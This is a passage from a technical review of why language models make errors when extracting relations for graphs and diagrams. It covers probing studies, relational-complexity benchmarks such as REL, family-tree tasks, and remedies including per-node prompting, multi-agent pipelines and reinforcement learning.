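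In some cases, the relation is present inside the model but unused. The counts of arrows at a node fit this well, since a probe could read them in the encoder and training the language model alone raised the scores considerably. Arrow direction also fits, but at a later stage. A probe could read it in the language model at the words that named the nodes, yet the model's answers were barely better than guessing. Similarly, for charts, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* reports that the correct coordinates of data points were readable in the image encoder even when the model answered wrongly. The paper attributes the errors to the handoff between the encoder and the language model.

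These findings may not apply to the largest models. Guo and colleagues found that direction was no longer a major problem for GPT-5.6. Outside researchers can't run the same tests on that model because its activations are not public.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

The same mismatch occurs in text-only models, although the tests use single questions rather than whole graphs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at cases where a model had chosen the wrong value in a task with competing variables. A probe on the final layer still found the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. That is well above the roughly one-third that Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe recovered.

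Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger, a relation that a model has to work out. One number was in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². For seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a probe was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right 50% to 70%. Ordinary training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. GPT-4.1, which is larger, scored 94.2% without that training.

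The closest evidence on causal arrows is less convincing than it first appears. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the story's answer at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

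Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly overlapped with the form of the question, so the wording may have given the probe some of the answer. They also built six sets of questions to distinguish a direct cause from other links, such as a shared cause. On these, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them to explain.

The form of the answer also mattered. On the stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when it had to say whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when it had to choose between two arrows in opposite directions. This suggests a model can fail to state a relation in one format and succeed in another. But the two questions don't test quite the same thing. If smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, so a model could choose the right arrow and still be wrong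 about whether smoking causes or prevents cancer.

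## Does difficulty depend on how many things must be related at once?

The tests of binding mostly involved relations between two things. Relations between three or more things might be even harder, and REL, a 2026 benchmark, found that models' scores fell sharply on such problems. But many of its hardest problems also require the model to discover an unstated rule, write a long answer or make no mistakes, so the results are only weak evidence of a limit on how many things a model can relate at once. Such a limit would also explain few of the errors in ordinary graphs, where most edges join only two entities.

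### What relational complexity means

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, proposed a way to measure how much a person has to consider at once. A task's relational complexity is the number of variables that the person must take into account together in the hardest step. For example:

- One: Fido is a dog.
- Two: a horse is bigger than a mouse.
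- Four: 1/2 equals 3/6, which depends on both numerators and both denominators.

The number of things that must be related at once is separate from the number of relations in a text and the number of steps in a task. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each step is simple, so the complexity stays low however many peas there are. The measure also assumes that people use the easiest method available to them. Someone adding up a long column of numbers can keep a running total, so each step involves only the old total, the next number and the new total.

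Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier studies of memory that adults can handle about four variables at once. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students how many interacting factors they could interpret with confidence in a statistical result. The most common answer was three, or four variables counting the outcome. People get around the limit by breaking a problem into steps or by combining several variables into one, as speed combines distance and time.

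Relational complexity is also different from how hard each item is to identify. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four models 500 family puzzles, each in two versions with the same people and relations. One version used ordinary words such as "parent", and the other used made-up words with definitions, such as "nuk (x,y) means x is a parent of y". When Gemma 4 26B had to answer without reasoning first, it solved 96.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 70.2% of those with made-up words. The wording caused this difference, because both versions required the model to relate the same number of people. With a budget of 512 tokens for reasoning, it solved 99.8% and 98.6%, so the difference almost disappeared.

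### The REL tests

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (ICML 2026) applies relational complexity to language models. It tests Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on problems from mathematics, biology and chemistry.

The mathematics problems are numerical versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. This is one of the paper's examples:

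| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 723 | 38 | 761 |
| 152 | 204 | 356 |
| 233 | 279 | ? |

In the first row, 723 + 38 = 761, and in the second, 152 + 204 = 356, so the missing number is 233 + 279 = 512. The model chooses from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The sample prompts do not state the rule, so the model has to discover it.

The paper gives this puzzle a complexity of 3, because the rule involves all three numbers in a row. The same rule in a 9 by 9 matrix would have a complexity of 9. These are the results for all seven rules:

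| Rule | Complexity in the paper | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers in a row are the same | 1 | At least 91%, even at 30 by 30 |
| Each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount | 2 | At least 91%, even at 30 by 30 |
| Every row has the same numbers in a different order | Length of the row | About 12% for Claude and Gemini at 30 by 30 |
| The last number is the sum of the others, some with a minus sign | Length of the row | 21% for GPT-5.2 at 9 by 9, about chance for the others |
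| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small puzzles, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small puzzles, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbors, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12% at every size |

The last three rules apply to stacks of matrices. "Modulo 7" means the remainder after dividing by 7.

In the biology problems, the model receives DNA sequences from a group of species and the species' family tree. It must decide whether distantly related species have the same stretch of DNA for reasons other than shared ancestry, and if so, list every species involved. Average accuracy across the three models fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25.

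Other things also affected these scores, such as the length of the sequences and how much of each sequence the shared stretch took up. The researchers used a regression to separate the effects. The number of species accounted for 24% of the explainable variation in Claude's scores, 32% in Gemini's and 44% in GPT-5.2's. The next most important factor accounted for 7%, 17% and 6%, respectively.

There are three main chemistry tasks, with these average scores:

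| Task | Complexity in the paper | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a set of molecules all have the same formula | 2 | 65.7% |
| Find the largest structure that a set of molecules share | 2 | 38.1% |
| List the molecules missing from a set with the same formula | Grows with the size of the set | 26.0% |

### Extra reasoning, examples and tools

The researchers then tried several ways to improve the results, including running some tests with limits of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Between the lowest and highest limits, GPT-5.2's accuracy on 9 by 9 row sums rose from 15.2% to 17.6%, and Claude's from 15.2% to 16.8%. The chemistry scores changed by only 0.4% on average.

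Adding one worked example to the prompt helped a little more. With fewer than 20 molecules, it raised the scores on the three chemistry tasks by 6.6, 3.4 and 6.0 points, to 77.0%, 43.3% and 32.7%.

For the biology problems, the researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to look for shared stretches of DNA, check which species had them consistently, compare those species on the tree and then answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with four species, from 15% to 25% with 10 and from 5% to 10% with 20. With 25 species it stayed at 5%.

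They also ran GPT-5.2 five times on each of 60 biology problems. Counting the best of the five answers raised the score from 46.7% to 60.0% with four species but made no difference with 10 or 20. The model therefore seems to have made much the same mistakes each time, though each level had only 15 problems.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* concludes that the main difficulty is tracking many bindings at once, because the other explanations it tested did not account for the decline. If that is right, giving a model more time or better instructions will not help much with the most complex relations.

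### Does the number of items cause the decline?

One reason for doubt is that even the highest token limit, 16,384, is too low to rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. On puzzles where every row has the same numbers in a different order, Claude sometimes went back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number. That success is hard to reconcile with a limit on binding, because applying the rule is the step that should require the model to hold all the numbers at once.

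That step also doesn't require holding all the numbers at once. Suppose one row has 4, 7 and 9, and another has 9, 4 and a gap. The model can cross 9 off the first row, then 4, and find that 7 is missing. A longer row takes more steps, but none of them is more complex. The same is true of row sums, where the model can keep a running total.

The paper uses this reasoning for the first two chemistry tasks. It gives both tasks a complexity of 2 however many molecules there are, because a model can compare the molecules one at a time. By that standard, which Halford and colleagues also used, the complexity of the first four matrix rules should not grow with the size of the matrix. The low scores on large matrices would then be evidence that models have trouble with longer procedures. The high scores on 30 by 30 matrices with simple rules don't rule this out, because a model can solve those by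 looking at only a few numbers near the gap.

#### Finding the rule

Much of the difficulty probably comes from working out the rule. When the rule added four or five earlier numbers, the models did better on larger stacks of matrices, which contain more examples of the rule. The models also had trouble with row sums in small puzzles. On 3 by 3 puzzles with five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 got 24.8% right and Claude got 20.8%, although each row involved only three numbers. Both did much better on the rule that adds four earlier numbers.

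The neighbor rule is the paper's clearest example of failure, but its complexity of 6 appears to be a mistake. According to the appendix, the program that made the puzzles added only four neighbors, all in the same layer. It also treated the edges as if they wrapped around, so in a 3 by 3 layer a number's neighbors are the other two numbers in its row and the other two in its column. This made-up layer follows the rule:

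| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | ? |

The missing number's neighbors are 4, 0, 5 and 6, which add up to 15. Dividing 15 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1. The arithmetic is easy for anyone who knows the rule, but few people would guess the rule from the numbers. The models scored about 12% on these puzzles and at least 56% on the others that add four numbers, so something other than the number of items must explain the difference. A test that stated the rule would show whether the models can apply it, and human scores would show how hard the rule is to find.

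#### Long answers and strict scoring

The biology scores depend heavily on the requirement that the list be exactly right. If a model had a 77% chance of identifying each species correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right 35% of the time and all 25 right only about 0.1% of the time. The models actually scored 1%, so their accuracy on each species may not have fallen at all. The regression can't show whether it did, because adding species gives the model both more to relate and more to list without a mistake.

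The chemistry scores aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The first task is a yes-or-no question, the second gives credit for finding a structure that overlaps with the right one, and the third measures the share of missing molecules the model found. Even if the scores were comparable, complexity wouldn't explain the larger drop, which was between the first two tasks, since they are equally complex. The third task requires listing 29 molecules on average, so a model could also score badly by stopping too soon.

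That may be what happened when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the chemistry toolkit RDKit. It found 9.4% of the missing molecules, compared with about 13% for GPT-5.2 without the toolkit. But about half of the molecules GPT-5.4 listed were right, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 seems to have written shorter, more accurate lists, and the two models' F1 scores were almost the same.

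The paper treats the toolkit result as a sign that the problem persists even when software handles the chemistry. But it does not report GPT-5.4's score without the toolkit, so the toolkit's effect is unclear. The molecules have only about six atoms other than hydrogen, and the researchers built the answer key with a program that generated every possible molecule. A model that could write and run such a program should have found most of them. The low score may reflect how the model used the toolkit, or what the setup allowed it to do.

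#### Interactions between mutations

Another biology test comes closer to measuring relational complexity. GPT-5.2 received measurements for every combination of two to six mutations in a protein and had to choose the best explanation of how the mutations affect one another. This task is harder to break into pairs because a third mutation may change how the first two interact.

On a fluorescent protein, the model's accuracy fell from 81.4% with two mutations to 27.5% with three, rose to 46.3% with four, then fell to 13.2% with five and 11.8% with six. Guessing would give 33% with two mutations and 25% with more. The large drop from two to three fits the idea of a limit on how many things the model can relate at once, but the rise at four does not, and the same rise occurred in both other proteins tested with three and four mutations. The scores for five and six mutations are well below chance,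 which suggests that something made the model prefer a wrong explanation. The number of measurements also grows with the number of mutations, from four with two mutations to 64 with six.

### More direct evidence on binding

*Slot Machines* (2026) tested binding with sentences that require a model to attach information about two entities to the same word. Large open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B often got these wrong, although most models were nearly perfect on simpler sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the most consistently successful. Both scored low on the REL tests, but a general inability to keep two bindings on one word is unlikely to be the cause.

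There is also some evidence that models represent larger relations. In *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, Kobrosly (2026) examined the activations of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as they read about relations that each join three to six things. The method treats the activations for the related words as points in space and checks whether they have a consistent orientation. In all three models, the orientation was more consistent for true groups of related words than for scrambled groups, and the difference was greatest when the method examined as many words at once as the relation joins. The signal did not simply get weaker as relations grew. These results are evidence against a strict limit of three or four things, although the prompts were artificial and a model that represents a six-way relation may not be able to use it.

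### Long chains and large families

Models can also do worse on longer problems when the complexity of each step stays the same. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, asked models how two people in a story were related, given a chain of family relationships between them. A model can work through the chain by combining two relationships at a time. For example, a father's sister is an aunt. The table compares GPT-5.4's accuracy with the result expected if it had a 93% chance of getting each step right:

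| Relationships in the chain | GPT-5.4 | Expected at 93% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89% | 90% |
| 4–5 | 78% | 78% |
| 6–7 | 68% | 67% |
| 8–10 | 60% | 56% |

The calculation uses the middle of each range and assumes that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 was about as accurate per step on long chains as on short ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy also fell, from 87% on the shortest chains to 57% on the longest. When a program corrected invalid steps and let the models continue, their scores on the longest chains rose to 75% and 71%.

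*ImplicitHop* (2026) found a sharper decline when models could not write out their reasoning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron followed a chain of three facts in the prompt at least 94% of the time. With six facts, Kimi's accuracy was 29%, and the other two did no better than chance.

#### DeepSeek-R1 and family trees

An older study shows how the length of the answer can make a model seem unable to relate things. So, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a list of facts about families of 10, 20 or 40 people and asked who had certain relatives. These are its average F1 scores over 100 problems of each kind:

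| Relative | 10 people | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Grandson | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Aunt | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Paternal great-aunt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

For sisters, the model only had to mark whether each person had one, which takes 40 entries for 40 people. For the other relatives, it had to fill in a table with one entry for every pair of people, 1,600 in all. Some of its answers broke off before the table was complete, and So and colleagues gave any table of the wrong size a score of zero. They see the token limit as the main obstacle. The definition of a grandson also doesn't become more complex in a larger family, so a limit on binding would not explain a fall in score from 0.92 to zero.

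The same model, DeepSeek-R1, did much better on *lineage-bench*, a benchmark of short quizzes about family relationships by the hobbyist fairydreaming. *lineage-bench* reports that the model's score fell from 96.5% on the smallest quizzes to 78.0% on the largest, a much smaller decline.

The low scores on paternal great-aunts, even in small families, are weaker evidence that complex relations are hard than they seem, because the formula that So and colleagues give for the right answers includes the sisters of the mother's father and leaves out the sisters of the father's mother. In ordinary English, the term includes the second group but not the first. A model that used the ordinary meaning would get about half the answers wrong in a balanced family, for an F1 of about 0.5.

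### Two entities or more

Naming an entity in an ordinary graph involves one item, and drawing an edge involves two. The REL models scored at least 91% on matrix rules with a complexity of 1 or 2, so going from one item to two does not seem difficult in itself.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) had models search very long lists for a run of words that met certain conditions. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had more trouble when the condition compared two neighboring words, for example by requiring alphabetical order, than when it concerned the letters in each word separately. But two random words are in alphabetical order about half the time, so the models had many false starts to rule out, and most of the tests limited their output to 16,000 tokens.

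Some decisions about an edge involve more than its two ends. For example, to leave out the false arrow from irrigation to income, a model must also consider yields. Halford and colleagues give this kind of inference a complexity of 3. Models often draw arrows for indirect causes, but GPT-5.4's results on family chains suggest that newer models can usually make inferences of this complexity.

In database design, a single relation can join three or more entities, such as a supplier, a part and a project. *ERUnderstand* (Ansari, Esmaeilkhani et al., 2026) tested how well vision-language models read 2,960 database diagrams. The models' F1 scores were above 0.74 on common elements but as low as 0.07 on relations with more than two entities. But they also scored as low as 0.14 on attributes that can have several values, such as a person's phone numbers, which belong to a single entity. Much of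 the difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliar symbols rather than the number of entities.

These relations also make up only about 12% of the relations in the collection, even though it includes many artificial diagrams designed to have more of them. None of the 995 relations in the diagrams that Ansari and colleagues took from existing databases are of this kind.

Most graphs avoid such relations by splitting them into pairs, which can lose information even when every edge is right. Halford and colleagues give an example with four facts:

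- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the school.

A graph could have edges from each person to the games they played and from each game to the places where people played it. All of those edges would be correct, but a reader could wrongly infer from them that John played soccer at the school. A separate node for each event, joined to its player, game and place, would prevent this. But to create that node, a model has to recognize that the three are part of the same event.

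## What makes the relations more accurate?

Relations become more accurate when a model answers about one entity at a time or is trained on the task. Stricter prompts gave only modest gains on class diagrams, and longer reasoning hardly helped on the REL tests. Each remedy also tests an explanation of the errors. For example, if missing nodes cause many of the wrong arrows, a better list of nodes should fix them. But the results are hard to interpret, because most remedies change several things at once and many improve the entities too.

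### Finding the entities first

Melnyk, Dognin and Das (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Generation From Text*, built an early system called Grapher that settles the entities before it looks for relations. It uses T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, and works in three steps:

1. T5 reads the text and writes a list of the entities, naming each one once.
2. For each entity, the system averages the vectors that T5 computed while writing its name.
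3. A smaller network takes each ordered pair of entities, subtracts one vector from the other, and either names a relation or answers that there is none.

The subtraction gives the network the direction of the relation. Irrigation minus yields is the opposite of yields minus irrigation, so the network can learn to treat them differently.

Most pairs of entities have no relation, so the network could do well in training by nearly always answering "none". One solution was to leave most of the unrelated pairs out of the training data, which improved accuracy by 10% to 20%. Another was to reduce the influence of easy cases by changing the penalty for each answer to −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. If γ is 2, an answer with p = 0.9 gets 1% of its usual penalty, and one with p = 0.1 gets 81%.

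On sentences from the *New York Times*, Grapher had an F1 of 0.918 on whole triples, compared with 0.832 for a T5 model that wrote the triples as a list. On a large set of Wikipedia sentences, Grapher scored 0.707, compared with 0.623 for ReGen, an earlier system that also wrote triples as a list. On WebNLG, a smaller collection, Grapher and ReGen scored almost the same, at 0.722 and 0.723.

Melnyk and colleagues also tried producing the entities from a set of learned vectors instead of a written list. With the same kind of network for the relations, F1 on WebNLG fell from 0.722 to 0.466. They attribute the drop to less reliable entities, though they did not score the entities separately.

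Grapher's advantage over list-writing models is weaker evidence about entities, because it could also come from checking every pair of entities. Like the graph parser, Grapher does this, so it can't miss a relation just by failing to list it. Its graphs were also small, with at most eight nodes and seven edges.

### Asking about one node at a time

*TopoAgent* describes a way to read diagrams that separates these causes better. The system runs GPT-4o in five steps:

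1. A program cuts the picture into regions and reads the printed text, and GPT-4o describes each region.
2. GPT-4o classifies the diagram, including whether its links run one way or both ways.
3. It makes a single list of nodes, leaving out text that doesn't name one.
4. For each node in turn, it lists only the connections that start there.
5. It merges these lists without looking at the picture again. A program then deletes edges to anything not on the node list, adds the missing half of two-way links, and removes fragments that are cut off from the main graph.

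The researchers removed one part at a time and measured the effect on F1:

| Version | Web-style nodes | Web-style edges | Network nodes | Network edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.6 | 45.8 | 87.3 | 58.1 |
| No region descriptions | 87.2 | 40.8 | 79.8 | 50.4 |
| No classification of the diagram | 95.3 | 45.6 | 84.7 | 52.6 |
| No separate question for each node | 95.7 | 39.4 | 86.6 | 49.3 |
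| No consistency check | 86.6 | 38.9 | 81.7 | 50.7 |

Asking about each node separately raised the edge scores by 6 to 9 points and barely changed the node scores. Most of the gain was in recall, which rose from 37.2 to 49.9 on web-style diagrams and from 44.6 to 56.8 on network diagrams. Precision rose by 3 points or less. GPT-4o therefore seems to overlook many connections when it has to list them all at once.

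Without this step, the system did worse on edges than GPT-4o did with a single prompt that included the cropped regions and printed text. The full system also beat a single prompt when both had the correct nodes, scoring 57.9 on web-style diagrams and 72.3 on network diagrams, about 8 points higher on each.

A diagram with n nodes needs n of these questions. Asking about every possible arrow separately would take n(n − 1), so a causal diagram with 25 variables would need 600 questions instead of 25. Even with the smaller number of questions, *TopoAgent* reports an average of 14 calls to GPT-4o per diagram instead of one, 98 seconds instead of 14, and nearly 12 times as many tokens. Some of the benefit may come from this extra computation. A fairer comparison would be with asking about the whole diagram 14 times and combining the answers.

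Asking the model a separate question about each entity might also help with text, since GPT-4.1 listed far fewer relations than the DocRED passages contain. But most of the relations it did list were wrong.

### Dividing the work among agents

*NOMAD* divides the work of drawing a class diagram among agents, each a language model (usually GPT-4o) with its own instructions and output format. The first finds the classes and attributes, the second connects the classes, the third combines the results into one structured record, and the fourth turns the record into PlantUML. An optional validator compares the finished diagram with the requirements and corrects it.

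The main test used Northwind, a sample business database from Microsoft, whose diagram has 21 classes. The researchers also used eight small exercises with requirements written by people. These are the F1 scores for GPT-4o:

| Test | Method | Classes | Attributes | Relationships, right type and direction | Relationships, right pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight exercises | One prompt | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
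| Eight exercises | Agents | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Northwind | One prompt | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Northwind | Agents | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Northwind | Agents and validator | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The large gain on Northwind came mostly from fewer errors in the type or direction of relationships between the right classes. A single prompt produced 22 of these errors, and the agents produced 3. But the researchers generated Northwind's requirements from the diagram, using rules that turned each association into a sentence naming both classes and the number of objects at each end. The agents therefore mostly had to copy relationships the text already stated.

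On the exercises, which are closer to real requirements, the gains were small and no larger for relationships than for classes. Most of the agents' remaining relationship errors were wrong types or directions. Having a separate agent for relationships doesn't help much if the text doesn't make the type of relationship clear.

Dividing the work also caused some new errors. In one exercise, the first agent gave a vehicle, a land vehicle and a marine vehicle the same attributes, such as speed and position. The second agent then made the land and marine vehicles inherit from the vehicle, so they no longer needed their own copies, but it had no way to send this information back to the first agent. *NOMAD* notes that dividing the work can lower the quality of small diagrams.

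The validator had mixed effects with another model, DeepSeek V3. The score for fully correct relationships rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but the score for connecting the right pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.89. Both results come from the single Northwind diagram.

### Training on the task

You et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B to find and correct its own errors when extracting relations from scientific papers. The model writes an answer, labels the errors in it with terms such as "missing relation" or "reversed entities", and then writes a corrected answer. It first learned from examples of errors that DeepSeek-V3 had labelled.

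The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score was its entity F1, plus twice its relation F1, plus half a format score. A further stage added the relation F1 of the first answer to the score, so that the model would not rely on the correction.

The table shows F1 on SciER and on papers that differ from the training data:

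| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Entities, SciER | Relations, SciER | Entities, other papers | Relations, other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.4 | 12.1 | 45.2 | 14.8 |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 82.8 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 38.8 |
| Then trained on labelled errors | 83.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 36.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning, general self-correction | 83.7 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 56.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning, labelled self-correction | 86.9 | 66.3 | 75.3 | 56.7 |

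The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the third row. Training raised relation scores more than entity scores, and reduced the gap between them on SciER from 30 points to 21. Labelling the errors added almost 4 points to the relation score on SciER but only half a point on the other papers, where most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

Training can also help entities more than relations. *Text2KGBench-LettrIA* (Plu, Moreno Escobar and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with small models trained to extract triples under a fixed schema, or list of allowed types. Its 4,860 sentences contain about three triples each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well as any of the general models, scored 0.66 on entities and 0.71 on relations. After training, Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 0.88 on entities and 0.83 on relations. The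 trained Qwen3, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.83 on entities and matched Gemini's 0.71 on relations.

Gemini scored higher on relations than on entities, which is unusual. The annotation rules probably explain part of it. An entity counts as correct only if its type is right, and under the rules Paris is a "place" unless the text calls it a city. A general model that labels it a city loses credit for a reasonable answer, while a trained model has seen many examples of the rule. But the training also carried over to an unfamiliar schema. When Plu and colleagues left one of their 19 schemas out of the training data, the trained Gemma 3 12B still scored 0.84 on entities under that schema, compared with 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.

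Other recent systems use reinforcement learning too. In *Agents-K1*, Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to extract both entities and relations. They report that it matched a 32-billion-parameter model on entities, but don't claim the same for relations. *EAGER* (2026), which extracts events, uses separate rewards to discourage invented items, missed items and excessive output.

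### Checking each relation against the text

Another approach is to have the model quote a passage to support each relation. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) uses a program to search the source papers for these quotations. When the program required 80% similarity, it flagged 7.7% of the relations. Excluding quotations that described tables and figures reduced the share to 1.4%.

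This shows that most of the quotations were real, but a real quotation may not support a relation, as with DeepSeek-R1's unjustified compositions. *LEC-KG* (2026) therefore finds sentences that mention both entities and uses a model to check whether they support the relation. The model then corrects or rejects the relation. A relation that spans two sentences may fail this check, because the system looks only for sentences that name both entities.

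*GraphMERT* (2025) also checks that the triple makes logical sense, since a triple can badly express a fact that the text contains. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) keeps uncertain relations but lowers their confidence scores. It multiplies the score by 1.0 if the text states the relation, 0.85 if the text implies it and 0.7 if the model inferred it, then by the strength of the evidence. A relation that starts at 0.9 would fall to 0.50 if the model inferred it from evidence with a strength of 0.8. This is sensible for a database of facts, but it would penalize many correct arrows in a causal diagram, because the text often leaves those links unstated.

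Checks like these can remove wrong relations but can't find missing ones. In the given-nodes test on academic papers, a perfect check would raise Claude Opus 4.5's precision to 1.0 but leave its recall at 0.54, for an F1 of 0.70 instead of 0.55. A check against the text would help much less, because when the model chose its own variables, most of the arrows it drew already had some support in the paper.

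### When a program can reject a wrong step

AI agents can build very large networks of relations when a program can check each one. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, translated a proof of about 15,000 pages into the proof language Lean in 24 days. The proof classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The Lean version has 2.05 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, 2026). If an agent relies on a theorem that doesn't justify the next step, Lean rejects the step and the agent can try again. The work also found 34 notable problems in the published proof.

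Causal diagrams and class diagrams have no such checker. The validity of a proof step depends only on the earlier statements and the rules of logic, but checking whether irrigation lowers the water table requires facts about the land and climate, and checking whether a text implies it requires knowing what the words mean. A program can reject an arrow to a variable that isn't on the list, or a class that inherits from itself, but it can't detect a plausible arrow that is false.

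### Better relations or just better entities?

A remedy that improves the entities will usually improve the relations too. The squaring rule from the given-nodes tests gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the entity score rises by 10%, the relation score should rise by about 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21) even if the model is no better at connecting things. The table compares that estimate with the actual scores:

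| Remedy | Tested on | Relation F1 before | Expected from entities alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node at a time | Web-style diagrams | 39.4 | 39.3 | 45.8 |
| One node at a time | Network diagrams | 49.3 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| Consistency check | Web-style diagrams | 38.9 | 47.4 | 45.8 |
| Consistency check | Network diagrams | 50.7 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Separate agents | Eight exercises | 46.2 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
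| Separate agents | Northwind | 52.1 | 57.2 | 92.3 |
| Learning to correct labelled errors | SciER | 59.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Learning to correct labelled errors | Other papers | 36.8 | 48.8 | 56.7 |

Better entities could account for all or nearly all of the gain in relation accuracy from the consistency check, from separate agents on the exercises, and from the training on SciER. But the estimate can't show whether the entities or the relations improved first. For example, the consistency check may have removed a false edge and, with it, a node that had no other edges.

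Asking about one node at a time is the remedy that most clearly helps relations in particular. This supports the idea that models leave out relations when they must produce a whole graph at once. The Northwind result shows that a model can also get a relationship's type wrong when the text states it plainly, and that a separate step for relationships can fix this.

Newer models have improved accuracy on web-style diagrams more than any of these methods. Even with all five steps and the correct nodes, GPT-4o scored far below GPT-5.6, which had to find the nodes itself. But on network diagrams, GPT-4o with the five steps did better than Claude Opus 5, so asking about one node at a time might still help some newer models.
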